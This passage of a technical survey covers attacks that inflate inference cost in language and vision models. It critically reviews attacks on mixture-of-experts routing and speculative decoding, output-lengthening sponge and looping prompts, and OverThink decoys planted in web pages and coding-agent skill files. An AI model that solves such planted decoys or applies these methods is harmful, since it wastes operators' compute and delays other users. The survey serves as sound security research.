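Skimming language models drop tokens from later layers once the tokens seem irrelevant to the answer. *No-Skim* (2023) alters the text so the model keeps more tokens, and reports a large increase in the average computation needed for inference. Finding a replacement for one word usually takes less than 10 seconds, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of words changed.

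AntiNODE attacks continuous-depth networks, which have no fixed stack of layers. They compute their output by solving a differential equation in steps, and the solver shortens its steps when it estimates that its error is too large. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe AntiNODE's objective as minimising the step size, which makes the solver take more steps, each of which runs the network again. Their survey also lists QuantAttack, which targets vision transformers that choose between number formats of different precision and makes them use the more precise ones.

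### Crowding tokens onto the same experts

If a mixture-of-experts model uses a fixed number $k$ of experts per token, an attacker can't increase the compute for each token and can only upset the balance of work between processors. A mixture-of-depths transformer also has a fixed compute budget, because it lets a preset number of tokens through each block.

*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the way operators spread experts over several processors. After each mixture-of-experts layer, the processors must combine their results, so they all wait for the slowest. Suppose a prompt has 16,000 tokens, each token uses two experts, and eight processors hold one expert each. The layer performs 32,000 expert evaluations. If the router spreads them evenly, each processor handles 4,000. If every token goes to the same two experts, two processors handle 16,000 each while the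 other six are idle. The layer then takes four times as long, although the number of operations is the same.

The general limit, for $M$ processors that each hold $E_d$ experts, is

$$\frac{\min(k,\,E_d)}{k/M}.$$

With experts spread evenly over eight processors, the busiest processor can receive at most 4 times the average load in Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, the maximum is 8 times the average.

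The router chooses experts based on a token's internal representation, so tokens with similar representations go to the same experts. With full access, an attacker could search for a prompt that makes the representations as alike as possible at every layer. Huang and colleagues found that a prompt repeating one token approximates this without using the model's weights or gradients. Almost any token works when each processor holds a single expert.

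They tested 13 models on their own servers and measured the time to first token, the wait before the answer begins. Arithmetic is the bottleneck in this phase because the model reads the whole prompt at once. On eight processors, batches made up entirely of attack prompts took 2.48 times as long as ordinary ones on Mixtral-8x7B and 1.22 times as long on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 slowed down less, despite its higher limit on slowdown, because the attacker cannot choose which processors hold the experts. If its eight crowded experts are placed at random on eight processors, the busiest processor will usually hold two or three of them. Spreading Qwen3 over 32 processors raised its slowdown to 2.15 times.

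The attack also delays other users in the same batch. On Mixtral, when attack prompts made up half of a batch, everyone in it waited 1.61 times as long. Across the models, the share of requests that missed a response-time target rose from 1 percent to between 1.4 and 13.6 percent.

Huang and colleagues also sent 20,000-token prompts to commercial services at a low rate. The Mixtral service took 25.8 seconds to begin answering an attack prompt and 5.3 seconds for an ordinary one, a ratio of 4.9. They report the slowdown as 3.06, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Imbalance alone cannot slow Mixtral more than fourfold, so if the true ratio is close to 4.9, something else must have contributed, such as queueing or faster handling of ordinary prompts, and an outside customer cannot separate these causes.

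### Operations, energy and time

ILFO, GradAuto and GradMDM are known as energy-oriented attacks, but the GradAuto and GradMDM experiments measure operations rather than the victim's energy use. The table compares the attacks by their largest factor of increase in each unit. The SlowFormer factor assumes that AdaViT needs 2.25 billion operations on clean images, as it did in the DeSparsify experiments.

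| Attack | Answers under attack | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| GradAuto | accuracy not reported | 1.96 in operations (ManiDP) |
| GradMDM | kept, with an extra loss term | 1.95 in operations (ManiDP) |
| DeSparsify, one image | accuracy about 1 point lower or less | 1.45 in operations (AdaViT); 1.72 in energy and 1.08 in time (ATS) |
| SlowFormer | accuracy 77 to 78 points lower | 1.42 in operations (AdaViT) |
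| RepetitionCurse | irrelevant to the attacker | 2.48 in time (Mixtral, own servers) |

Yehezkel and colleagues point out that AdaViT and A-ViT only set dropped tokens to zero, and the processor still multiplies the zeros. Energy and memory use therefore stayed almost the same under attack. The operation counts for these two designs show what a better implementation could save.

ATS does remove the dropped tokens, so it was the only design on which they measured hardware effects. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the attack raised the time per image from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds and the energy from 2,663 to 4,595 millijoules. Average power rose from about 210 to 330 watts. An operator who only timed the requests would see the 8 percent slowdown but not the 73 percent increase in energy.

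The same model without ATS needed 10.9 milliseconds and 3,020 millijoules per image. ATS made the model slower even on clean images, because choosing the tokens takes time, and under attack it used 52 percent more energy than the plain model. Switching ATS off on this card would make the model faster but use 13 percent more energy on ordinary images, and the attack would have no token dropping to undo.

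## Experiments on speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time only when the full model accepts the drafter's tokens, so an attacker tries to make it reject them. In 2026, three research teams published attacks that do this by adding a short suffix to the model's input. All three report slower generation, but they disagree about whether the attacks preserve the model's answers.

### The acceptance rule

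The drafter and the full model each give every possible next token a probability, $q(v)$ for the drafter and $p(v)$ for the full model. The drafter samples a token from $q$, and the full model accepts it with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right).$$

A drafted token always passes if the full model's probability for it, $p$, is at least as high as the drafter's, $q$. If $q$ is twice $p$, the token passes half the time. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0, p(v)-q(v))$, so the finished text follows exactly the same distribution as the full model's own output. A few months after Leviathan and colleagues published the scheme, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) reported in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that it made a 70-billion-parameter model run 2 to 2.5 times faster.

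The average chance of acceptance is the chance of drafting each token times the chance that it passes, summed over all tokens:

$$\sum_v q(v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)=\sum_v \min\big(p(v),q(v)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the overlap of the two distributions. Suppose the drafter gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the full model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the full model rejects one drafted token in five. It rejects only the first of the three tokens and always replaces it with the second.

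Many systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The full model then accepts a drafted token only if it matches the model's own top choice. Some drafters propose a tree of alternatives, and the full model accepts whichever branch matches its top choices.

### Why early rejections cost most

Each draft continues the one before it, so the first rejection wastes all the later drafts. If $a_j$ is the chance of accepting draft $j$ once the earlier ones have passed, a pass that checks $m$ drafts yields on average

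$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{i}a_j$$

tokens, counting the one that the full model supplies itself. This extends Leviathan and colleagues' formula for the mean accepted length to drafts with different chances of acceptance. With four drafts accepted at 0.9 each, this gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.10. At 0.3 each, it gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + 0.008 = 1.43, so the full model needs 2.9 times as many passes for the same text. An acceptance rate of 0.9 is realistic but high. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates typical rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models.

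Rejecting an early draft token reduces a pass's output more than rejecting a later one. If the attacker lowers only the first draft token's chance of acceptance from 0.9 to 0.3, the pass yields 2.03 tokens on average. With the same change to the fourth draft token, it yields 3.66.

Acceptance also falls without an attacker. According to *Osprey* (2026), a leading drafter does noticeably worse on text unlike its training data, which reduces the speed-up. Part of any measured slowdown may therefore come from the text being unfamiliar rather than from the attack, so comparisons with random suffixes are useful.

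### Three ways to score a suffix

All three teams use the same kind of gradient-guided search as attackers on early-exit language models. The attacker needs complete access to the full model to craft the suffix, but not to use the suffix afterwards. The teams differ in what they optimise and where they place the suffix.

In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) craft a separate 20-token suffix for each prompt and append it directly. Their score is the average of $-\log p(v)$ over the drafted tokens, which rises as the full model assigns those tokens lower probability. To keep the answer intact, they also measure how far the suffix shifts the full model's distribution from its clean version, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. These goals conflict because a good drafter proposes tokens that the full model is likely to produce.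 They therefore remove the part of the attack gradient that would change the KL divergence, using the same kind of projection that GradAuto applies to conflicting gates. They also discard any candidate suffix whose divergence exceeds a preset limit.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, craft one five-token suffix from ten mathematics problems and reuse it on every prompt. Their attack, ADSD, maximises

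$$\sum_v q(v)\,\max\big(0,\ \log q(v)-\log p(v)\big),$$

which counts only the tokens that the drafter rates above the full model, since the acceptance rule can reject no others. A KL penalty again protects the answer, and early positions in the output get more weight. The suffix sits after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model treats it as the start of its own answer. An ordinary chat user cannot write there, unless the service lets callers begin the answer themselves.

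Jones and colleagues assume an attacker with less control, who, like the news publisher described earlier, plants a 20-token suffix inside a document that the application then wraps in its own instructions. Their attack, Speedbump, minimises the sum of products in the formula above, with an estimate in place of each $a_j$. Speedbump-P estimates $a_j$ as the probability that the full model gives to the drafted tokens, so the attacker needs to see only the drafts. Speedbump-D uses the overlap and needs the drafter's full distribution.

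The choice of score affects how well an attack works. If the full model's probability for a draft falls from 0.9 to 0.09, a logarithmic score rises by 2.3. It rises just as much for a fall from 0.01 to 0.001, which doesn't help the attacker because the full model would reject that draft anyway. Jones and colleagues tested the logarithmic scores of Mistletoe and ADSD in their own search on mathematics problems. Averaged over three decoding methods, the mean accepted length fell from 3.70 to 3.56 with Mistletoe's score and 3.42 with ADSD's, compared with 3.09 for Speedbump-P and 2.90 for Speedbump-D.

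### How much the suffixes slow generation

Jones and colleagues attacked seven decoding methods on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. One method uses a separate draft model with 68 million parameters. Medusa, Hydra and three generations of EAGLE draft with small modules that take the full model's internal states as input, and the seventh copies matching passages from the prompt. The tasks were solving school math problems (GSM8K), writing short Python programs (HumanEval) and summarizing news articles (CNN/DailyMail).

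Under greedy decoding, Speedbump-P cut the speed-up by an average of 18.0 percent on mathematics, 12.2 percent on code and 36.8 percent on summaries. The largest effect was on summaries with EAGLE-3, where the mean accepted length fell from 5.68 to 1.77. The full model then needed 3.2 times as many passes per token, and generation took 2.4 times as long. Random suffixes changed the mean accepted length by at most 0.04 on mathematics and summaries. On code they lowered it by up to 0.31, and several of the crafted suffixes did no better than the random ones.

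When the model samples its tokens instead of decoding greedily, the speed-up without an attack is smaller, and an attack can make speculative decoding slower than plain decoding. On summaries, attacks reduced EAGLE-3 from 2.78 to 0.96 times the speed of plain decoding, and the separate drafter from 1.32 to 0.90. The most damaging single suffix reduced the speed to 0.79. Medusa and Hydra resisted attacks better under sampling than under greedy decoding, because when sampling they accept any draft whose probability under the full model exceeds a threshold, even if it is not the top choice.

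The attack's success also depends on chance in the search. Of three Speedbump-P suffixes for EAGLE-2 on summaries, one had almost no effect on tokens per pass (4.08 before, 4.07 after) and another cut them to 1.78. An attacker can run the search several times and keep the best suffix, so the averages understate the threat.

Sun and colleagues tested the Mistletoe attack on Medusa, Hydra and the EAGLE methods, using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They report that it cut the speed-up by about half on dialogue, code and mathematics, and the mean accepted length by 27 to 29 percent. The drop in accepted length is the more reliable figure. Without the attack, Medusa on Vicuna-13B reportedly ran 3.26 times faster than plain decoding on dialogue while yielding only 2.48 tokens per pass. That is impossible if a pass with drafts takes at least as long as one without, so the timings must include some other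 difference between the two programs. Measured in passes, Mistletoe's largest slowdown was a factor of 2.1, for EAGLE-3 on mathematics.

Wang and colleagues mainly attacked Qwen2.5 14B with a separate 0.5-billion-parameter drafter that proposed ten tokens at a time. On GSM8K, the average time per answer rose from 26.1 to 42.3 seconds (62 percent), and speed fell from 81 to 52 tokens per second. Two newer verification methods, which check draft tokens in blocks instead of one by one, slowed down by about as much. With a 32-billion-parameter full model, the time rose by 35 percent. EAGLE-3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 77 percent of its speed.

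The absolute times are hard to interpret. At 81 tokens per second, 26 seconds is enough for about 2,100 tokens, yet the stated output cap was 512. Ratios of speed are more trustworthy. In one headline result, the GSM8K suffix made code generation take 2.4 times as long, but tokens per second fell only 1.4-fold. The answers must therefore also have become about 1.7 times as long, which is what length attacks aim for directly.

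Jones and colleagues ran one request at a time. They note that batching reduces the time speculative decoding saves, so an attack has less to remove, but that rejected drafts would then take compute from other users. They did not measure either effect.

### Whether the answers survive

| Attack | Suffix | Placement | Evidence on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistletoe | 20 tokens, one per prompt | end of the prompt | perplexity up from 2.5 to 49.2; no accuracy reported |
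| ADSD | 5 tokens, shared | start of the model's answer | GSM8K accuracy 82.1% before, 80.2% after |
| Speedbump-P | 20 tokens, one per task | inside a document | GSM8K accuracy down by 39%, summary score by 48% (relative) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that Mistletoe preserves output quality, but Jones and colleagues infer that most of the slowdown from their own attack, Speedbump, came from changing what the model wrote. They added a KL penalty to Speedbump on GSM8K and raised its weight in steps. In seven of eight combinations of attack and decoding method, the strongest penalty recovered 70 to 93 percent of the lost accuracy but removed 66 to 95 percent of the reduction in mean accepted length.

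Most of this conflict comes from the metric. Sun and colleagues measured how often the text repeated itself and its perplexity, but never checked whether the attacked answers were right. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step. On GSM8K with EAGLE-3, it rose from 2.5 to 49.2. That is far below the 334 they got without trying to protect the answer, but the output was still hardly preserved. Even a suffix they optimised only to leave the output unchanged raised perplexity to 213.

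Their KL limits are also too loose to rule out many changes to the answer. They allowed an average divergence of 5 on mathematics, 7 on dialogue and 15 on code. If the clean model is certain of its next token, a divergence of 5 (in natural logarithms) lets that token's probability fall to 0.7 percent, and a divergence of 15 to less than one in a million.

Tailoring the suffix to each input, or placing it at the end of the prompt, seems to make the attack stronger. With EAGLE-2, Vicuna-13B and GSM8K, Mistletoe cut the mean accepted length by 34 percent in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The cut was only 3 percent when Jones and colleagues used Mistletoe's score to craft one shared suffix and placed it inside the document. However, the shared suffix also lacked Mistletoe's projection step, and nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

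Some separate evidence suggests that placement matters. Wang and colleagues' random suffixes at the start of the answer cut the number of accepted drafts by 17 percent and accuracy by 12 points, but random suffixes inside a document barely affected acceptance in Jones and colleagues' tests. *Attention Drift* (2026) notes that drafters are often sensitive to changes in the chat template, the fixed text and markers around each message. A suffix next to the assistant's marker alters that region. However, the two experiments used different models, and Wang and colleagues may have picked the best of several random suffixes.

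ADSD shows that a shared suffix can disrupt speculative decoding without ruining the answers. Its single suffix cut the number of accepted drafts on GSM8K by 39 percent and accuracy by only two points. Without the KL penalty, accuracy fell to 70.3 percent. ADSD is the best evidence against a general rule that a stealthy attack must be weak, but it has limits. On the Llama 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped from 87.2 to 80.2 percent. When Wang and colleagues reused the suffix on summaries, the quality score fell from 0.204 to 0.043. In both of their sample answers, the model solves the problem correctly but first writes stray text, a code-like name in one and a phrase resembling an instruction in the other. A reader might notice this text even though a check on the final number would miss it.

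The kind of drafter probably explains part of the difference between ADSD and Speedbump. If the full model's distribution $p$ must stay fixed, the overlap can shrink only if the drafter's distribution $q$ moves. A separate drafter reads the suffix itself, so a suffix can mislead it without changing the full model's output. Wang and colleagues saw this when their small drafter, run alone on the attacked prompt, produced irrelevant code. A module that reads the full model's internal states should be harder to mislead on its own. The one exception in Jones and colleagues' penalty test is consistent with this: Speedbump-D against the separate drafter kept a 12 to 16 percent reduction in mean accepted length at every penalty weight. Mistletoe's gradient conflicts with its own constraint because it treats the drafted tokens as fixed, so it can make them less likely only by changing $p$.

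An attack on a separate drafter can therefore cause a modest slowdown while leaving the answers nearly intact. For drafters built on the full model's internal states, the evidence conflicts. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty removed most of the slowdown along with the damage to the answers. But ADSD cut EAGLE-3's speed by 77 percent on GSM8K while lowering accuracy only from 63.8 to 57.5 percent. The two experiments used different full models and placed the suffix differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

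### Transfer to other drafters and models

An attacker may know which open model a service runs but not which drafting method it uses. Jones and colleagues tested the Speedbump-P suffixes crafted against the separate drafter on the other six methods. On GSM8K, the transferred suffixes cut the mean accepted length by 1.20 on average, more than the 0.73 from suffixes crafted for each method. They kept about 70 percent of the effect on summaries and had little effect on code. Speedbump-D suffixes had almost no effect on other drafters, except on code.

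Changing the full model reverses the pattern. Speedbump-P kept only 12 to 43 percent of its effect when transferred between Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B. Speedbump-D kept almost all of its effect with the separate drafter, which was the same for both models, but transferred inconsistently with the other drafters. This is evidently because Speedbump-P works by changing what the full model writes, while Speedbump-D works partly on the drafter.

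In Sun and colleagues' transfer tests, suffixes crafted against EAGLE-3 cut Medusa's mean accepted length on GSM8K from 2.51 to 1.67, while suffixes crafted against Medusa itself cut it only to 2.32. The two methods share the full model but not the drafter, so a suffix that works on both probably changes the full model's behaviour. Jones and colleagues think their own attack is unlikely to work on a service that runs an undisclosed model unless it transfers better.

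### Drafters made from the model's own layers

None of the three studies attacks a drafter made of the full model's early layers, or of the full model with some layers skipped. Such designs combine speculative decoding with early exits. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that its early layers predict better, drafts each token with the first $E$ of its $L$ layers, and checks the drafts with the remaining layers. The check corrects any mistakes, and the method ran 1.34 to 2.16 times faster than plain decoding.

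The possible damage follows from the cost of drafting. A cycle with $d$ drafts takes about

$$1+d\,\frac{E}{L}$$

times as long as one full pass. With four drafts from the first 8 of 32 layers, that is 2 passes. At an acceptance rate of 0.9 the cycle yields 4.10 tokens, for a speed-up of 2.05. At 0.3 the speed is 0.71 times that of plain decoding, and if every draft fails it is 0.5. A small separate drafter that takes 5 percent of a pass per token would leave 0.83 in the same worst case. An attack on a self-drafting model could therefore do more than remove the saving, at least until the operator switches speculation off.

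Finding such an input may not be hard, because the attacker needs the early layers to disagree with the last one, and they often do on ordinary text. In one example from Elhoushi and colleagues, an unmodified Llama model predicted the right token at layer 7, switched away from it between layers 22 and 26, and then switched back. Even after their training, the middle layer of Llama 2 7B answered 4 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23 percent for the last layer, so hard questions alone might cause many drafts to be rejected. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) warns that careless layer skipping during drafting lowers acceptance and adds rounds of drafting and checking, even without an attacker.

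Some self-drafting systems use confidence to decide how many layers to run for each draft, and *SpecBound* (2026) limits how far such a system may draft ahead. An attacker could try to slow these systems in two conflicting ways. Flattening the predictions at the early exits, as in DeepSloth, would make each draft take longer but also bring it closer to the full model's choice. Inducing confident mistakes would get drafts rejected but keep them quick to produce. No one has tested which attack would slow a real system more, or whether the answer could stay intact.

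## Experiments that lengthen generated text

A language model's predictions determine when it emits the end-of-sequence token, and therefore how many forward passes a request takes. Delaying that token is the attacker's most effective way to increase compute, because it adds passes that an ordinary request would not need, and usually only the output cap limits how many.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the operator's cost for one request as

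$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost per token and the three lengths count the tokens of the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often write far more reasoning than answer, and some services hide the reasoning from the user. An attacker can therefore add thousands of tokens without changing what the user sees.

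### Sponge examples

The first attacks of this kind date from 2020. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for fixed-size inputs that make a network use as much energy or time as possible, and proposed two ways such inputs could work.

One way to slow a language model is to increase the number of tokens it processes. These models split unfamiliar words into fragments. With a typical English vocabulary, for example, one 16-letter word becomes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven when one letter is wrong. The compute a translation model needs grows with the length of both its input and its output, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

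The other mechanism is denser activations. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the zeros. An input that leaves fewer zeros makes those chips use more energy, even if the answer isn't longer than usual.

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random strings, scores each by its energy use and keeps the highest-scoring tenth. It then creates new strings by joining the left part of one kept string to the right part of another and changing some words at random. An attacker with full access can estimate the score from the number of operations inside the network, while one with limited access measures response time or energy use. The main experiments used a pool of 1,000 strings for 1,000 rounds, so the search may have tried up to a million inputs.

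A consumer graphics card running one English-to-German translator used 28 joules for an ordinary input and 875 for a sponge example, 31 times as much, and the time rose from 0.27 to 7.25 seconds. Energy use rose by factors of 26 and 28 on two other translators, but by only 4.3 on an English-to-French one. The three high factors are similar, which would fit outputs that continued until they reached a length limit.

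Results were mixed on tasks where the model does not write an answer. Energy use roughly doubled at most on two tasks that only require the model to choose a label. It rose up to 27-fold on a third, which asks what a pronoun refers to, so long outputs cannot explain every large increase. The effect was smaller on image networks, where the researchers used gradients to enlarge the activations.

Sponge examples are nonsense strings, so there is no correct translation to preserve, and the attacker has to send them directly. Even random strings made the translators use 1.4 to 2.8 times the usual energy. When the attacker had limited access, searches guided only by measured time or energy also made the English-to-French translator use more time or energy. Sponge examples crafted on one translator and sent unchanged to others raised time and energy by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to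 43 on the translator used for the search.

### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

NMTSloth, the attack in *LLMEffiChecker* (2022), starts from a real sentence. It uses gradients to find the part of the sentence that most affects when the translator stops, which requires full access to the model. It then changes a single character or token to make the end-of-sequence token less likely. On three public translation systems, this raised response time by 85 to 3,153 percent, an amplification factor of 1.9 to 32.5.

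The top of that range is possible only because the caps on output length are so high. Of the 1,455 public translation models surveyed in NMTSloth, 1,370 capped output at 500 to 600 tokens, many times the length of a typical translated sentence. The attack doesn't keep the translation correct in any useful sense, since a short sentence that comes back as several hundred tokens is visibly wrong.

Verbose Images applies the same idea to models that read pictures. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the model becomes less likely to end its description. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reran this attack on InstructBLIP, an open model that describes images, using 200 photographs from each of two collections. The average description grew from 86 to 332 tokens on one collection and from 73 to 452 on the other. On the first, time rose 3.6-fold, from 4.9 to 17.8 seconds, and energy use rose 2.9-fold.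 Random noise had no effect on length. Computing the pixel changes requires gradients through the model, so this attack also needs full access to it.

Engorgio extended the method to large language models. The attacker uses gradient descent on the token embeddings to find a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely at every position of the output. The Engorgio team tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and reported outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as usual, reaching more than 90 percent of the maximum output length. The prompts look like gibberish and contain no request, so there is no correct answer to compare the output with.

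### Why suppression weakens, and how repetition helps

An attack on the end-of-sequence token has to succeed at every step. Suppose the model ends its output with probability $h$ at each step. The chance that it writes at least $N$ tokens is

$$(1-h)^N.$$

For a 90 percent chance of reaching 500 tokens, $h$ must stay below about 1 in 4,700. For the same chance of reaching 16,384 tokens, a cap that some reasoning experiments use, $h$ must stay below about 1 in 155,000. The prompt also loses influence as the model's own text accumulates after it.

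Another difficulty, described by Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Chatter Attack*, is that models usually sample their tokens, so the same prompt produces different text each time. The attacker optimises the prompt to lower the end-of-sequence probability along one particular output, but a single unexpected token in the next run can lead to a different output, for which the prompt was never optimised.

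Once a model has written the same passage several times, the most likely continuation is usually another copy, so the end-of-sequence token stays improbable without further help from the prompt. LoopLLM, an attack from 2025, uses gradients to find prompts that push a model into such a loop. The paper reports that outputs reached more than 90 percent of the output-length cap, compared with about 20 percent for earlier attacks. The attack combines gradients from several open models to help the prompts transfer to other models.

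*Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes the same looping, which it calls recurrent generation, across mainstream language models, and gives a method for finding inputs that cause it using only queries, without gradients. LingoLoop, an attack on models that take images as input, both delays the end-of-sequence token and causes loops. It suppresses the token more or less strongly depending on the part of speech of the preceding word, and restricts the model's internal states so that the text starts to repeat.

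An attacker can also optimise a prompt to make the model repeat a specified text. In one early attack, the target was a greeting written 24 times. When Miao and colleagues re-ran it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average answer to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) grew from 424 to 1,159 tokens. On a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32b, the answers became slightly shorter. The target is a long sequence, so one deviation can break the repetition.

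### A benchmark for attackers who can only send queries

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for attackers who know how a model splits text into tokens and can observe its output, but cannot compute gradients, and compares two such attackers.

The simpler one, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven ordinary English words. It scores a prompt of $\ell$ tokens that produces $L$ tokens of output under a budget $B$ as

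$$R = L - 2\ell - 5\,(B - i),$$

where $i$ is the position of the end-of-sequence token, and the last term disappears if the model never emits one. With a budget of 1,000, a five-token prompt that stops the model at token 900 scores 390, while one that runs to the limit scores 990. The steep penalty steers the search towards prompts that never end. The other attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small network that learns by reinforcement learning to write a prefix for a requested output length.

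On Phi-3, a small open model, the average "over-generation factor" was 1.39 for EOGen and 2.70 for RL-GOAL, and 46 percent of RL-GOAL trials reached the budget. Manu and colleagues calculate this factor by dividing the output length by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so it is not an amplification factor. For a version of Phi-3 with a window of 4,096 tokens, 2.70 would mean about 11,000 tokens. The factor cannot exceed 1 if the software running the model stops a request once the prompt and output fill the window.

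The benchmark gives the model a few words to continue, so there is no correct answer for an attack to change and no obvious normal length to compare the output with. It is useful because it shows that limited access to a small model can be enough to stop it from ending its text.

### OverThink: decoy problems in documents

An attacker can lengthen a reasoning model's output without interfering with the end-of-sequence token, because these models write more when a problem seems to need it. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, use this against applications that fetch outside material, such as web pages or code. The attacker takes a page that the application is likely to read and adds a decoy, a self-contained problem that takes many steps to solve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning before answering.

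An easier problem can make a better decoy than a harder one. Kumar and colleagues gave six kinds of problem to three reasoning models and counted the reasoning tokens. Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 tokens on average, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for quantum physics questions. They suggest that a model reasons longest when it can check each small step and go back when it finds a mistake. Most of their experiments use Markov decision processes, which are planning problems that require a long series of simple calculations.

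The attacker then refines the decoy in repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker runs the model several times on each candidate decoy with a dummy question, and scores the candidate by the average logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, which dampens the large variation between runs. A language model then writes new variants of a few high-scoring candidates for the next round. The attacker needs only queries and token counts, from either the target or a substitute model.

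The planted text must also give the model a reason to solve the decoy problem. Otherwise, the model may ignore the problem or mention its solution in the answer. Kumar and colleagues make the solution determine a trivial detail of the answer. Generic planted text works in any document. Tying the decoy to facts in the surrounding text takes more effort but makes it harder to remove.

The table gives the results for the generic version on o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released in December 2024. FreshQA contains factual questions with a Wikipedia article attached, SQuAD contains questions about short passages, and the other three tasks require reasoning over a long story.

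| Task | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Under attack | Factor | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% / 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% / 100% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% / 72% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% / 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% / 64% |

The attack adds a similar number of tokens in every row, 6,400 to 7,300, because the decoy determines how many are added. The factor of increase depends on how much reasoning the user's question needs without the attack. The often-quoted factor of 46 is so large because o1 hardly needs to reason about a SQuAD passage.

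The factors also count only reasoning tokens. On FreshQA, o1 reads a document of about 7,300 tokens, which the operator also pays for. If an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token, as Kumar and colleagues' prices for GPT-5.5 Pro imply, the bill for a FreshQA question rises about fourfold instead of 13-fold. The bill for a SQuAD question still rises about 34-fold because the passage is so short.

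The nine models in the main experiment answered nearly as well under attack as before. On the three story tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 27 comparisons and rose in 6, with an average loss of about 3 points. Each comparison used only about 50 questions, so individual changes are weak evidence, but the overall direction suggests that the attack slightly reduces accuracy. In a typical attacked run, the model stopped and answered by itself before reaching the output cap.

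Tailoring and refining the decoy made the attack stronger. In a smaller test on FreshQA, GPT-5's reasoning grew from about 560 tokens to 15,500, a factor of 27.7, while its accuracy stayed at 86 percent. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, grew from 550 tokens to 12,800, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent and its score for staying on the user's topic fell by a fifth.

Decoys transfer between models, though unevenly. Decoys refined on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than those refined on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys refined on the smaller o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, compared with 18-fold for those refined on o1.

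### Coding agents, pictures and newer models

A 2026 revision of the OverThink paper extends the attack to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and writes files to complete a task. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in a project's instructions, in its code, and in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task. Decoys in skill files worked best, raising reasoning tokens 4.3-fold in Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8-fold in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7-fold in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. All the code the agents wrote still passed its tests.

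Counting only reasoning tokens understates the effect on some agents. In Claude Code, the poisoned skill file raised output tokens 4.2-fold, from about 2,500 to 10,500, because the agent wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

The image version of the attack adds visible but irrelevant details, such as an art style or a caption in another language, instead of making small pixel changes. In a test with only 15 altered images, it lengthened reasoning 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6.

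*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns robots whose model reads text in the scene around them. Only text that seemed to demand reasoning reliably lengthened the model's reasoning, and combining several demands worked much better than a single sentence. Certain words in the first 32 output tokens predict a long answer, so the attacker saves search time by generating full answers only for the most promising candidate texts.

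Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under the generic attack, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 reasoning tokens, while GPT-5 (August 2025) used 3,610. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) used 1,710, while Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used about 3,900.

The OpenAI comparison gives this some support, because both models used about 560 tokens on the same questions without an attack. But o1, which is older than both, used 7,150 under attack, so the trend depends on which model the series starts with. For Claude, comparing only the token counts under attack would give the same result if Fable 5 reasoned longer about everything.

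### ReasoningBomb: short puzzles that take long to solve

ReasoningBomb is designed for an attacker who sends requests directly, for instance through a flat-fee subscription. Liu and colleagues train a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible.

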